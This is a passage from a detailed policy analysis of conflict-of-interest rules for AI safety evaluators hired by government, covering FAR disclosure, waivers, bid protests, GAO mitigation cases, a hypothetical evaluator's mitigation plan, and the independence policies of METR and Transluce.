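| Bids and draft agreements for new developer work | Gives evidence of income the evaluator expects |
| Free computing and early model access, and who can withdraw them | Shows dependence that the income figures miss |
| The donors behind the $4 million in grants | Shows whether developer money arrives indirectly |
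| Similar work for foreign governments | Shows possible competing interests abroad |
| Unexpired limits from earlier government contracts | Shows whether the evaluator may take this job at all |
| Affiliates' and likely subcontractors' developer clients | Shows conflicts outside the evaluator's own accounts |
| Existing firewalls, funding rules and other procedures | Shows what protection is already in place |

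The officer should check whether the evaluator's percentages include the government contract it is bidding for. With that contract, the evaluator's income is $12 million, and A provides 25 percent of it. Without it, the income is $8 million, of which A provides 37.5 percent and the two developers together provide half. Both sets of figures are truthful, and an evaluator would naturally prefer the first. The second is more useful because it shows where the evaluator's income would come from if the government doesn't hire it or later lets the contract lapse.

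It is not always clear which of these facts are relevant interests. For example, a donor may have once worked for A and still own its shares. An evaluator in doubt should probably include the donor, since an unnecessary line in a disclosure does little harm and an omission could later look like concealment.

### The officer's decision and the bidder's reply

The contracting officer must use the disclosures to decide whether a conflict exists, and must resolve any conflict before the award. The current FAR leaves most of the reasoning to the officer. The Federal Register proposal lists factors to weigh, including how much subjective judgment the work involves, whether the conflict would arise once or throughout the contract, and how closely the agency can supervise the work. It also states that an agency may be unable to accept a contractor with significant financial ties to the industry concerned,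 whatever safeguards the contractor offers.

Under the proposal, an officer could rely on a bidder's disclosure unless other information contradicted it. An officer who had reason to suspect an omission could ask for more information. This is practical because few purchasing offices have time to audit every bidder. However, an evaluator's dependence on free computing or early access could go undisclosed if neither the evaluator nor the officer thought of it as an interest.

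Suppose the officer concludes that the hypothetical evaluator depends too much on A. Under the current FAR, the officer must tell the evaluator, give reasons and allow a reasonable opportunity to respond before passing it over. The evaluator might correct a mistake about its income, offer to end its work on A's newest model, or propose other safeguards. The 2025 proposal would require the notice to be in writing. Before disqualifying a bidder for impaired objectivity, the officer would also have to explain in writing why less restrictive measures would not protect the government.

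Officers can be reluctant to negotiate because an agency that lets one bidder revise its bid may have to open discussions with the others. The proposal would exempt exchanges about a bidder's safeguards from this requirement if conflicts were not scored in the competition and the exchange did not change the rest of the bid. The officer could therefore ask the evaluator to strengthen its rules on contact with A's staff without reopening the competition. If the evaluator handed the testing of A's model to another organization, the exemption would no longer apply, because the technical plan and probably the price would change.

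### Waivers

When an agency wants a contractor whose conflict cannot be adequately resolved, the contracting officer can request a waiver, a formal decision that applying an OCI rule in that case would not be in the government's interest. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the request must be in writing and state the extent of the conflict.

The agency head or a designee decides, but this power can't be delegated below the head of the contracting activity, the official responsible for purchasing across an agency or a large part of one. A contracting officer eager to finish a purchase therefore normally needs a more senior official to agree. The request and the decision go into the contract file, but Subpart 9.5 doesn't require the agency to publish them.

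The case for giving the hypothetical evaluator a waiver would probably be that every other qualified bidder has developer clients too. That may be true, but an agency could make the same argument for later contracts. The Federal Register proposal would forbid waivers for a whole class of contracts and require the agency to explain in each waiver why other methods of addressing the conflict wouldn't work. The agency would therefore have to show again for each contract that AI evaluators are scarce, and new ones might have entered the field since the last waiver.

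Under the proposal, agencies would need waivers in fewer cases, because contracting officers could accept some risks of impaired objectivity without one. But an agency would still need a waiver to award a contract to an evaluator that had helped write the contract's requirements, if no other remedy worked.

### Conflicts that arise after the award

An evaluator's relationships can change quickly. Suppose that six months into the work, a third developer, C, offers the hypothetical evaluator $2 million a year, and CAISI is about to add C's model to the tests. Under the Commerce clause, the evaluator should tell the contracting officer about the offer before accepting it.

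The Federal Register proposal would give contractors across the government five days to report a new conflict, a change in a known one, or an old one they had just discovered. They would have to suggest what to do about the conflict and describe it in enough detail for the agency to judge it. If the agency found no acceptable solution, it could end the contract. The proposal estimates that 891 contractors a year would each file three reports after winning their contracts.

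The proposal also requires officers to consider conflicts each time they place an order under a larger contract. This would suit AI testing, because an agency might hire several evaluators under one long contract and then order tests model by model. The hypothetical evaluator could test C's current model in March without a conflict but have one by September, if C has become a client.

A reporting duty does little if the agency ignores the reports or never asks for missing ones. Tillipman cites a 2017 inspector general review of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which found that the bureau did not actively enforce the disclosure and mitigation requirements in its vendor contracts.

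### Bid protests and the "hard facts" standard

Much of the outside pressure on agencies comes from losing bidders. A bidder that believes the winner has an unresolved conflict can protest to the agency itself, to GAO or to the Court of Federal Claims. GAO normally decides within 100 days, and a prompt protest there usually stops work on the contract until it rules. GAO can only recommend a remedy, whereas the court can order one, but agencies usually follow GAO's recommendations.

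In *Steel Point Solutions*, a 2021 case that Tillipman cites, GAO found that the agency had not reviewed the winner's potential conflicts until after a competitor protested.

A protester needs "hard facts," which were missing in the cargo-pallet case. In the invented case, these would include a signed contract under which A pays the evaluator $3 million a year and a statement of work that lets the evaluator choose the tasks. A rumor that the evaluator's director is friendly with A's executives would not count as a hard fact.

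The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, has told judges to defer to a contracting officer's decision. In *Axiom Resource Management v. United States* (2009), a losing bidder for military health work challenged an agency's acceptance of Lockheed Martin's plan for managing its conflicts. The trial judge found the plan inadequate, but the appeals court overturned that ruling. It held that the judge should have asked only whether the officer's decision was arbitrary, capricious or unlawful, and should not have relied on evidence the agency had not considered.

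*Turner Construction v. United States* (2011) applied similar limits to GAO. The Army had chosen Turner to build a hospital at Fort Benning, Georgia. Competitors protested that a company involved in planning the purchase had been negotiating to buy Turner's design partner. GAO upheld the protests, and the Army ended Turner's contract. Turner sued and won the contract back because GAO had set aside the contracting officer's detailed investigation without hard facts to contradict it.

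After *Axiom* and *Turner*, a protester is most likely to win against an agency that barely investigated or ignored obvious facts. Agencies therefore have a good reason to document their analysis, and courts are unlikely to develop a strict limit on how much income an evaluator can receive from developers.

The 2025 proposal in the Federal Register would write the hard-facts standard into the FAR as a protection for bidders. An officer should not disqualify a contractor on "mere innuendo and supposition" or because it could theoretically act in bad faith. An officer could still act on the incentives that A's payments create, since this doesn't require assuming that the evaluator is dishonest.

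A waiver leaves a protester with little to challenge. GAO generally checks only that the waiver is in writing, that it describes the conflict and that the right official approved it. GAO doesn't decide whether granting the waiver was a good idea.

The FAR overhaul would change some protest procedures but not the basic system. Ward & Berry's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Continues to Progress* explains that the proposed Part 33 would replace text duplicating GAO's protest rules with a reference to those rules. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026) reports that the changes proposed in June 2026 would provide for more disclosure and a 35-day target in protests made directly to an agency. These changes could make agency protests more attractive to a small evaluator with little money for lawyers, although the evaluator would be asking the agency to admit its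 own mistake.

### Whether protests reach AI evaluation

Protests work best when several companies compete for a valuable contract and know each other's business well. AI evaluation is a small field, so it meets the second condition better than the first. A rival evaluator with developer clients of its own might also decide not to protest, because a protest can draw attention to the protester's own conflict plan, as it did in the *PURVIS* case.

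The parties with the strongest interest in an unbiased test often can't protest. GAO hears protests only from actual or prospective bidders with a direct economic interest in the award. Developer B could suffer if the evaluator favored Developer A, but B isn't bidding to do the testing. A member of the public who worries about dangerous models has even less standing.

Some agreements have no losing bidder. If CAISSI hired an evaluator without competition, another evaluator could protest that it should have had a chance to bid. If CAISSI signed a research agreement (CRADA), as it did with Scale AI, a rival could usually challenge only the decision to use that type of agreement. GAO also can't hear most protests over smaller task orders under an existing contract.

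Another gap concerns conflicts that arise after an award, because GAO reviews awards and generally leaves contract management to the agency. If a developer bought half of an evaluator a few months after the award, competitors could complain to the contracting officer, but they would normally have to wait for the next competition to protest.

A protester may also struggle to find hard facts, because a bidder's disclosures are usually not public. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information, which would probably cover much of a client list. During a protest, the protester's outside lawyers may see some of this material under a protective order, but they can't share it with their client. Evaluators that publish their funding, or that include disclosure checklists in their public reports as some now do, give competitors much better evidence than secretive ones do.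 This makes an open evaluator easier to challenge under the rules, although openness should also help it persuade the contracting officer.

The public may learn a good deal from a successful protest, because GAO publishes its decisions with confidential passages removed. Outsiders know about Northrop's sonar systems and ITT's foreign customers largely because competitors protested. If nobody protests an AI testing contract, the officer's analysis of the evaluator's conflicts will probably stay in the agency's files.

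The False Claims Act can reach some conflicts that protests miss, because the suit doesn't have to come from a losing bidder. A private person, including an employee of the contractor, can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered. Tillipman cites a 2005 federal court ruling that a contractor's failure to disclose an OCI can amount to a false claim, and a 2022 settlement in which a contractor paid $425,000 over alleged false claims related to conflicts.

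The invented evaluator could lose far more than that. If it hid its income from A and a court treated one year's contract price as the government's loss, triple damages would come to $12 million, its entire annual income. However, the Act covers false claims for government money or property. An evaluator that works with CAISI under an unpaid research agreement sends no bills, so an employee who discovered a hidden conflict there would probably have no case under the Act.

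## Mitigation plans: firewalls, recusal, subcontracting and exclusion

A contracting officer who finds a significant potential conflict of interest must "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" it before awarding the contract, unless the agency grants a waiver. The bidder usually proposes how to do this in a mitigation plan. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) offers little help with writing one. Under Subpart 9.5, agencies normally resolve significant conflicts by restricting the contractor's later contracts, and the subpart doesn't use the word "firewall". Agencies and contractors have worked out most of the other remedies themselves, and GAO has accepted some of their plans and rejected others.

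### How the remedies work

A firewall stops information from passing between two parts of an organization. The January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register lists the usual elements: separate teams and workplaces, limits on access to buildings and computer systems, separate pay systems, and nondisclosure agreements. At an AI evaluator, the staff who test models for the government would have their own accounts, document storage and chat channels, which colleagues working for developers couldn't access.

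Szeliga describes a firewall that GAO approved in the 2003 *LEADS* case. The winning bidder's staff would help an agency plan and manage its purchases, and would see information that could help their employer win other contracts. The bidder promised continuing training, written nondisclosure agreements, document controls and an audit every six months.

A firewall also has to exist in practice. In GAO's *Johnson Controls World Services, Inc.* (2001), the winner's subcontractor had useful information from earlier government work and no meaningful procedures to keep it from the people writing the bid. According to Szeliga, the bid writers had contacted staff who were supposed to be behind the firewall. The agency later gave every bidder access to the same database and to officials who could explain it. GAO accepted that solution, but an agency couldn't share secret test questions this way.

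Nondisclosure agreements, in which employees promise to keep what they learn confidential, add the threat of legal action to the other barriers. They are inexpensive but hard to enforce if nobody notices the leak.

Recusal means a contractor keeps the contract but steps aside from the tasks that cause the conflict. Somebody has to identify those tasks in time, and somebody else has to do them. In the 1997 *Epoch Engineering* case, the winning bidder was to analyze submarine and ship noise, and one of its subcontractors built such vessels. GAO accepted a plan under which the winner would screen each task before assigning it to that subcontractor. In *LEADS*, government specialists agreed to take over when the winner would otherwise have had to assess its own contracts.

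A contractor can also hand the conflicted task to a firewalled subcontractor. In the 2001 *Deutsche Bank* case, the winning bidder was to manage mortgages for the Department of Housing and Urban Development, including some on properties it had assessed under an earlier contract. An independent subcontractor would evaluate those properties and report directly to the department, so the winner couldn't soften the findings. Under the 2025 proposal, too, a subcontractor reduces the risk only if the conflicted company has no influence over its work.

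Divestment removes the interest itself, usually through a sale. For most evaluators, it would mean ending a client contract and collecting the last payment. An evaluator partly owned by a developer has less control. For example, Scale AI can't make Meta sell its 49 percent stake.

A limit on future work lets the contractor do the current job but bars it from certain later ones. In the proposal's standard clause, the contracting officer fills in the forbidden work and the date or event that ends the ban. Exclusion, the most severe remedy, keeps the bidder from getting the contract.

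An agency can also prevent some conflicts by changing what it buys. The proposal suggests writing work statements that don't call for subjective judgment, or getting advice from more than one contractor. CAISSI, the NIST testing center formerly called CAISI, could hire two evaluators with different clients to test the same model, although it would pay roughly twice as much.

| Remedy | Impaired objectivity | Biased ground rules | Unequal access to information |
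|---|---|---|---|
| Separate staff and data systems | Little help alone | Little help | Main remedy, if in place before the information spreads |
| Nondisclosure agreements | No help | No help | Useful with a firewall |
| Recusal | Works if the task is separable and someone else can do it | Works if the contractor steps aside before drafting | Works if it comes before access |
| Firewalled subcontractor | Works if the subcontractor is independent and reports to the agency | Helps if the subcontractor drafts the requirements | Helps if only the subcontractor sees the information |
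| Government review of judgments | Helps if the checks are specific | Helps if officials can rewrite the requirements | Little help |
| Divestment | Works once the sale is complete and paid for | Removes the motive, but not slanted terms already written | Doesn't erase what staff know |
| Limits on future work | Helps if the bias comes from hope of that work | Main remedy | Helps if it bars work where the information is useful |
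| Exclusion | Works | Works | Works, but as a last resort |

### Why a firewall rarely cures impaired objectivity

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) chose the contractor SRA to run its computer systems, a job that included commenting on designs SRA produced under another DEA contract. SRA offered, if necessary, to manage the two contracts through separate organizations and to bar staff on one from supporting the other without written permission. In *Nortel Government Solutions, Inc* (2008), GAO called this firewall "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity because staff on both contracts would still work for SRA and have an incentive to benefit it.

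The same reasoning applies to the invented evaluator. Suppose a strict firewall kept the staff testing developer A's model from seeing any files about the evaluator's other work for A. They would probably still know that A was the largest client. If A left after a harsh report, the evaluator would lose a quarter of its income, and those staff could lose their jobs. A separate pay system could protect their bonuses, but it would not prevent the evaluator's loss of income.

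A firewall could in principle do more if it hid the developer's identity from the testers, since they can't favor a client they don't recognize. METR's codenames don't hide it from the researchers who run the tests. Experienced testers might well recognize a model from its answers anyway, and the managers who approve the final report would probably know which developer made it.

GAO's *Leidos, Inc* (2019) explains when a firewall can help. Leidos wanted to run a cloud computing program for the Air Force with a subcontractor that was also advising the Air Force on its computing strategy. That advice could affect how much work the program received. The subcontractor offered a firewall and nondisclosure agreements, but GAO found them inadequate because the teams on both sides of the firewall belonged to the same organization. In the cases where GAO had accepted a firewall for impaired objectivity,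 the contractor had moved the task to a separate entity and used the firewall to isolate the conflicted company.

Agencies still confuse impaired objectivity with unequal access to information. Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* describes a Federal Election Commission purchase in which one bidder, CME, was already providing purchasing support to the official who would choose the winner. The commission had set up a firewall to keep CME's support worker away from the competition. GAO upheld a protest by a rival, Castro & Company. According to Inside Government Contracts, a procurement law blog, GAO observed that the firewall seemed to address unequal access to information, which Castro had not alleged.

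The 2025 proposal would put much of this into the FAR. Where impaired objectivity could seriously harm the work, contracting officers "should not accept" a firewall as the only remedy and should consider adding others. Because the wording is "should" rather than "shall" and covers only significant risks, an officer could still accept a firewall alone, for example for an evaluator with one small developer client.

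### When government review is enough

The DEA also argued that its own staff would vet SRA's comments and make every final decision. GAO was not persuaded, because neither the DEA nor SRA had explained how the vetting would work. The DEA added that review meetings took only 2 percent of the contractor's time, but the chair of the DEA's evaluation panel had estimated that reviews took 10 to 15 percent. GAO considered the exact share less important than whether the reviews mattered to the agency's mission.

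The Air Force made a better case in GAO's *Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2025). SAIC was bidding to build a mobile command system that would have to work with other command software. SAIC was already integrating that software for the Air Force, so its advice could favor its own product. The Air Force planned six technical design reviews and kept final approval over SAIC's recommendations. It also changed the competition so that the software would not count toward any requirement. GAO found this reasonable. Inside Government Contracts' *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (2025) concludes that final government approval is usually not enough on its own but can be part of a broader plan.

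Two older cases in Szeliga's guide show the same difference. In *D.K. Shifflet* (1989), a contractor was to evaluate communication plans it had written. GAO allowed this because officials would see the raw data and several offices would review the surveys for bias. In *J&E Associates* (1998), the Army wanted to let colleges advise service members on which courses to take, and promised to watch for conflicts. GAO found the promise inadequate because the Army had not said what it would do when a college recommended its own courses.

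For an AI test, this kind of review would require CAISSI's specialists to read the full record of prompts and answers, rerun some of the tasks and decide whether the evaluator has searched hard enough. A signature on the final report would not be enough. But CAISSI has less need for the evaluator if it can do much of this work itself.

### When the conflicted work can be separated

Recusal and subcontracting work best when the conflict affects a small, distinct part of the job. In the 2007 *Business Consulting Associates* case, GAO accepted a mitigation plan where only one subcontractor had a potential conflict, which affected only a small portion of the work. In the *Alion* dispute over radio spectrum, by contrast, the tasks were too closely connected to separate.

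Leidos's subcontractor had also offered to recuse itself if the Air Force asked for its advice on the cloud program. The Air Force replied that it needed the subcontractor's advice on every part of the strategy, that the subcontractor couldn't recuse itself on its own authority, and that nobody had said who would replace it. GAO agreed that the offer was insufficient.

An AI testing contract falls somewhere in between. Another organization can test developer A's model fairly easily, but the protocol is harder to separate because its questions and scoring rules affect every developer's results. An evaluator that recuses itself from testing A's model but still writes the protocol can influence A's results.

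Biased ground rules are the hardest type of conflict to mitigate after the fact. In the cargo-pallet case, Hertling wrote that a contractor with this conflict must stay out of the competition unless one of the FAR's exceptions applies. Taber could compete because it had taken part in development work and other companies had contributed to the design. The Air Force had also replaced the wide panels that Taber favored with narrower ones that more companies could make. CAISI could follow that example by having government chemists or a second evaluator revise a draft protocol before using it in a competition.

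### A plan for the invented evaluator

The hypothetical evaluator has 12 qualified technical staff, 8 of whom have worked for developer A in the past two years, so a strict staff firewall would leave 4. Suppose the $4 million government contract pays for 48 staff-months: 16 to write the protocol, 16 to test A's model and 16 to test B's. Each staff-month costs about $83,000, including computing and overhead.

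The following plan assumes that none of the four remaining employees has worked for B.

1. **Interests.** This plan covers the evaluator's income from developers A and B, and any free computing or early model access from either.
2. **Project team.** Only the four named employees who have not worked for A or B in the past two years will work on this contract. They will do no work for any developer until six months after it ends.
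3. **Information.** The team will use separate accounts, storage and chat channels. Each member will sign a nondisclosure agreement. The evaluator will sign one with each developer and give copies to the contracting officer.
4. **Protocol.** CAISSI will approve the mix of tasks, the scoring method and the danger threshold in writing before anyone tests a model.
5. **Developer A's model.** A subcontractor with no past, present or planned income from A or B will test A's model and report directly to CAISSI. The evaluator will answer the subcontractor's questions only in writing, with copies to CAISSI, and will pay the same price whatever it finds.
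6. **Developer B's model.** The project team will test B's model and record every run. CAISSI will rerun and rescore a random tenth of the tasks. The team will not stop searching for a dangerous ability until a CAISSI specialist agrees.
7. **Pay and supervision.** The team's pay and promotion will not depend on developer income. Its leader will report to a board member who has no part in winning developer work.
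8. **New income.** The evaluator will not accept new or increased income from A or B without the contracting officer's written consent.
9. **Later work.** The evaluator will not advise any developer on the protocol until CAISSI retires it or two years pass after the contract ends, whichever comes first.
10. **Compliance.** A named compliance officer will keep the access logs, and an outside auditor will check them every six months. The evaluator will report any breach within five days. It will propose an updated plan within 30 days of a relevant change in its ownership, management or subcontractors.
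11. **Breach.** CAISSI may remove an employee from the project, withhold payment, have another organization repeat the affected tests at the evaluator's expense, or end the contract.

Clause 5 does the most to address impaired objectivity, because it takes the judgment about the largest client away from the evaluator. It requires a qualified subcontractor without ties to A, and finding one could be the hardest part of the plan. Even with a fixed price, a subcontractor that hopes for more work from the evaluator might want to please it.

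Clause 6 is weaker because B pays the evaluator $1 million a year, so the evaluator still has a reason to judge B leniently. CAISSI's checks can only limit the effect of that incentive. The contracting officer could ask the subcontractor to test B's model too, but the evaluator would then do little except write the protocol.

### What the remedies would cost

Without any restrictions, the evaluator could assign eight people to the contract and finish in six months, spending two months on each part. The table compares this with several remedies. The comparison assumes that the work divides evenly among the staff and that a subcontractor would send four people, who would need a month to learn the protocol before testing.

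| Remedy | Technical staff on the contract | Time to finish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 8 | 6 months | $4 million contract price |
| Strict staff firewall | 4 | 12 months | Separate systems and some supervision |
| Recusal from A's model | 8, for the protocol and B's model | 4 months, plus the time to hire and use another tester for A's | Evaluator loses about $1.33 million of the contract |
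| Subcontractor for A's model | 8, plus 4 from the subcontractor | 7 months | About $333,000 extra |
| Cap on A at 10% of income | 8 | 6 months, once existing work for A has run down | Evaluator loses $2 million a year |
| The full plan | 4, plus 4 from the subcontractor | 9 months | About $583,000 extra, including $250,000 assumed for compliance |

The strict firewall is cheap but slow. Four people would need four months to test one model, and the developer might release it before they finished. If two of the four had worked for B, the remaining two would need two years to complete the whole contract.

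Recusal would make the evaluator slightly more dependent on A, whose share of its income would rise from 25 to 28 percent as the total fell from $12 million to about $10.7 million. CAISSI would also have a different team testing each model, which makes the results harder to compare. Using a subcontractor creates the same difficulty, although both teams would follow one protocol.

A cap directly weakens the evaluator's motive for bias. With $9 million from other sources, a 10 percent cap would let the evaluator accept $1 million from A, the same amount as from B. If a harsh report made A 20 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected loss would fall from $600,000 a year to $200,000. The evaluator would no longer have a financial reason to treat A better than B, though it would still have one to be lenient with both. The cap would also cost the evaluator $2 million in revenue, enough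 to support two of its 12 technical staff.

The cap depends heavily on whether income includes the government contract. If it doesn't, the evaluator could accept only about $556,000 from A. Excluding the contract is safer, because the contract could end while A was still a client.

### Checking that the evaluator follows the plan

A mitigation plan has to be in place before the work it covers begins. In a protest by L-3 Services, GAO found that the winning bidder's subcontractor had seen competitively useful information on an earlier job. The agency did not receive even drafts of the plans for protecting that information until the earlier job was over. GAO upheld the part of the protest about unequal access to information.

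The plan's wording also has to match the work. PubKGroup describes a contract that involved validating both enrollment and payment data, some of which a subcontractor had supplied. The plan kept the subcontractor's staff from validating payment data but didn't mention enrollment data. The agency argued that the terms were interchangeable, but GAO found that the solicitation distinguished between them. Mondaq's *Agency Said Awardee Fully Mitigated OCI* advises contractors to make sure their technical proposals reflect their mitigation plans. If the invented evaluator's proposal praised the experience of the eight staff its plan excludes, a competitor could easily argue that the two documents conflict.

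The 2025 proposal would make the approved plan part of the contract and let the government review how the contractor carries it out. The contractor would have to report every breach, including breaches by government staff or subcontractors, and say how it would prevent another. The proposal estimates that 1,114 contractors a year would each file three responses about mitigation plans and spend half an hour on each, though a detailed plan for an AI evaluator would surely take longer.

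An access log shows that an employee working for A opened a file from the government project, but not that two colleagues discussed it. Rescoring catches grading mistakes. If the evaluator wrongly marked 20 of 600 answers in B's favor, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 88 percent of the time. Neither check would show that the team had stopped searching for a dangerous ability too early. To find that out, CAISSI would need specialists or a second evaluator to continue the search.

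A compliance officer gives CAISSI one person to hold responsible, but that officer works for the evaluator and has the same reason to keep A happy. The plan would be stronger if the officer could contact CAISSI without a manager's permission and if CAISSI chose the outside auditor.

American courts generally won't enforce a contract term that only punishes a breach, so a fixed payment for breach should be a reasonable estimate of the government's loss. The cost of repeating one model's tests, about $1.33 million here, would be a sensible basis. A payment that large could ruin a small nonprofit, and that risk might make its staff less willing to report an honest mistake. A smaller payment for breaches that the evaluator promptly reports would reduce this problem.

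### Excluding conflicted evaluators in a small field

The best argument for strict exclusion is that most mitigation plans leave the evaluator's incentive in place. They rely on officials to notice bias in work the agency outsourced because it lacked the expertise to do it. A biased safety test could also lead the government to overlook a dangerous model, which is worse than the usual result of a bad purchase. Exclusion might also gradually enlarge the pool of evaluators without developer income, since nobody has much reason to start one while agencies keep accepting evaluators that have it.

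One reason for flexible mitigation is that exclusion could rule out more skilled evaluators. Suppose an experienced evaluator with developer clients would find a certain dangerous ability 80 percent of the time, and an inexperienced one without such clients would find it 50 percent of the time. The experienced evaluator would still report the danger more often if it hid or played down less than 37.5 percent of what it found. Exclusion could therefore give the government a more independent test that misses more dangers. The 2025 proposal reflects a similar tradeoff. It describes barriers between affiliated companies as "resource intensive" but allows them when they would increase competition in "a narrow industry field".

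The current FAR also favors mitigation over exclusion. In *AT&T Government Solutions, Inc* (2008), GAO upheld AT&T's protest after the Navy excluded the company from a competition over a perceived conflict without evaluating its mitigation plan. An agency that wants to exclude every evaluator with developer income would need to explain why no plan could work for the particular contract.

CAISSI should probably exclude the hypothetical evaluator from testing A's model but not from the whole contract. The evaluator could still contribute its experience to the protocol, where CAISSI can check each choice before anyone runs a test. If no independent subcontractor is available, the case for excluding the evaluator entirely is much stronger, because CAISSI would otherwise have to trust the evaluator's judgment about its highest-paying client.

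## Conflict rules that evaluators and developers set for themselves

Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) often doesn't apply to AI model testing, because developers arrange much of the testing of their own models and governments arrange some of the rest through research agreements. Evaluators and developers have written their own conflict rules for this testing. The main shared standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025. The Forum is a group of twelve research organizations, including METR and Transluce. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

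### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Joe Bak-Coleman, an academic researcher, quotes AEF-1's main conflict-of-interest provisions in a critical review, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

An evaluation meets Section 2.2, on control, if the "system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The system provider is the developer of the model being tested.

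Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". One numbered item covers any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. Another covers whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, and the checklist repeats that question. Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy.

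Control is a much higher threshold than the one in the FAR, under which a contractor has a conflict if its objectivity "might be" impaired. Developer A provides a quarter of the invented evaluator's income but can't appoint the evaluator's directors or edit its reports. The evaluator could probably meet section 2.2 and would then only have to disclose the money. Under the FAR, a contracting officer would have to find a remedy for the same income.

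It would also be hard to say whether Meta "controls" Scale AI. Meta owns 49 percent of Scale without voting rights, and Scale's chairman runs AI at Meta. Scale could argue that Meta lacks control because it has no votes, but a skeptic could answer that the chairman gives Meta control without them.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets out stricter terms for embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside a developer with access to internal material. It calls on developers to use evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs and that have no other significant business with such companies. The evaluators should also refuse any payment that depends on their findings. Under those terms, the invented evaluator would probably have to give up its other paid work for A before sending staff there. The letter is only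 a request, so a developer that ignores it breaks no agreement.

Evaluators that write the standard for calling their own work independent have something close to a biased-ground-rules conflict. But accountants and lawyers also write many of their own rules, and few people outside AI testing know enough about it to write this standard. Publishing the standard at least lets outsiders look for gaps, as Bak-Coleman did.

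### The METR and Transluce policies

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the general test that METR applies to its staff. METR writes down the full details of a person's potential conflict and their part in the work, then asks whether an outsider who read all of this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The Commerce Department's contract clause contains a similar test.

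Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated November 3, 2026, has more fixed rules. It also allows some kinds of money that METR refuses.

| Subject | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from developers | Refuses it | Permits it, including fees for evaluations, but had done no paid evaluations by November 2026 |
| Free computing | Accepts free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering | Accepts credits and discloses them in the research that uses them |
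| Donations from developers' employees | Refuses donations that they make or direct | Accepts them and publishes their share of yearly revenue |
| Equity | Staff shareholdings fall at least under the general test | Holds none as an organization; recuses staff with a significant financial interest, including through a spouse or dependent |
| Recent employment | Falls at least under the general test | No set look-back period, though staff must report potential conflicts |
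| Recusal | One way to reduce a conflict; METR discloses what remains | Required for current employees of the developer and people with a significant financial interest in it; otherwise recusal or closer supervision |

The largest difference concerns donations. In 2025 Transluce received 32 percent of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. The donors attached no restrictions, and no developer gave Transluce money directly.

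The 32 percent is a larger share than the invented evaluator gets from developer A. Anthropic can't order its employees to stop giving, so the donations give it less leverage than a contract of the same size would. But people who give away part of their holdings in a company may dislike a harsh report about it, and the report could reduce the value of the holdings they have left to give. Transluce publishes the percentages, so readers can judge this for themselves, which most evaluators' statements about fees don't allow.

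The figures depend on Transluce's definition of a developer's employee, which covers only donors who worked for the developer at the time of the gift. An Anthropic engineer who donated the day after resigning would not count, even if all of the engineer's savings were in Anthropic shares. However, the policy treats affiliated bodies under substantially the same leadership, such as the OpenAI Foundation, as developers.

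METR used to have a looser rule. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, and kept such gifts below half of its funding. Barnes gave this as an example of METR's own conflicting incentives. Transluce's 38 percent would have met the old limit, but METR would now have to refuse all of it.

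Outsiders can easily check a fixed rule, such as Transluce's on recusal. METR's general test can cover situations nobody thought to list, but it requires METR's staff to guess how much an outsider would trust them, and people tend to overestimate this.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents their conclusions and describes what Anthropic made them leave out.

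Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly to analyze data. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Its estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An analyst who wanted the report to sound calm or alarming could have led with the low or high figure without misstating anything. METR published the range, which limits how far such a preference could mislead a careful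 reader.

A conflict of interest could have biased the estimate in either direction, because it isn't obvious which figure Anthropic would have preferred. Evidence that a company's AI is rapidly speeding up its own research worries people concerned about safety, but it might appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

METR disclosed, as Bak-Coleman reports, that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. It answered "No" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate because the evaluator didn't yet have the job. The FAR's rule on personal conflicts also covers negotiations over a future job, so a contractor under that rule would have to keep the evaluator off the task until it had resolved the conflict.

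Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information. METR could say whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

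The job talks and free tokens matter more when readers can't see the evidence, because they can't check the analysis for bias and have to rely on what they know about the analysts. METR's disclosures are valuable in that situation, but a reader who learns that one team member was talking to Anthropic about a job still can't rerun the analysis without that person.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

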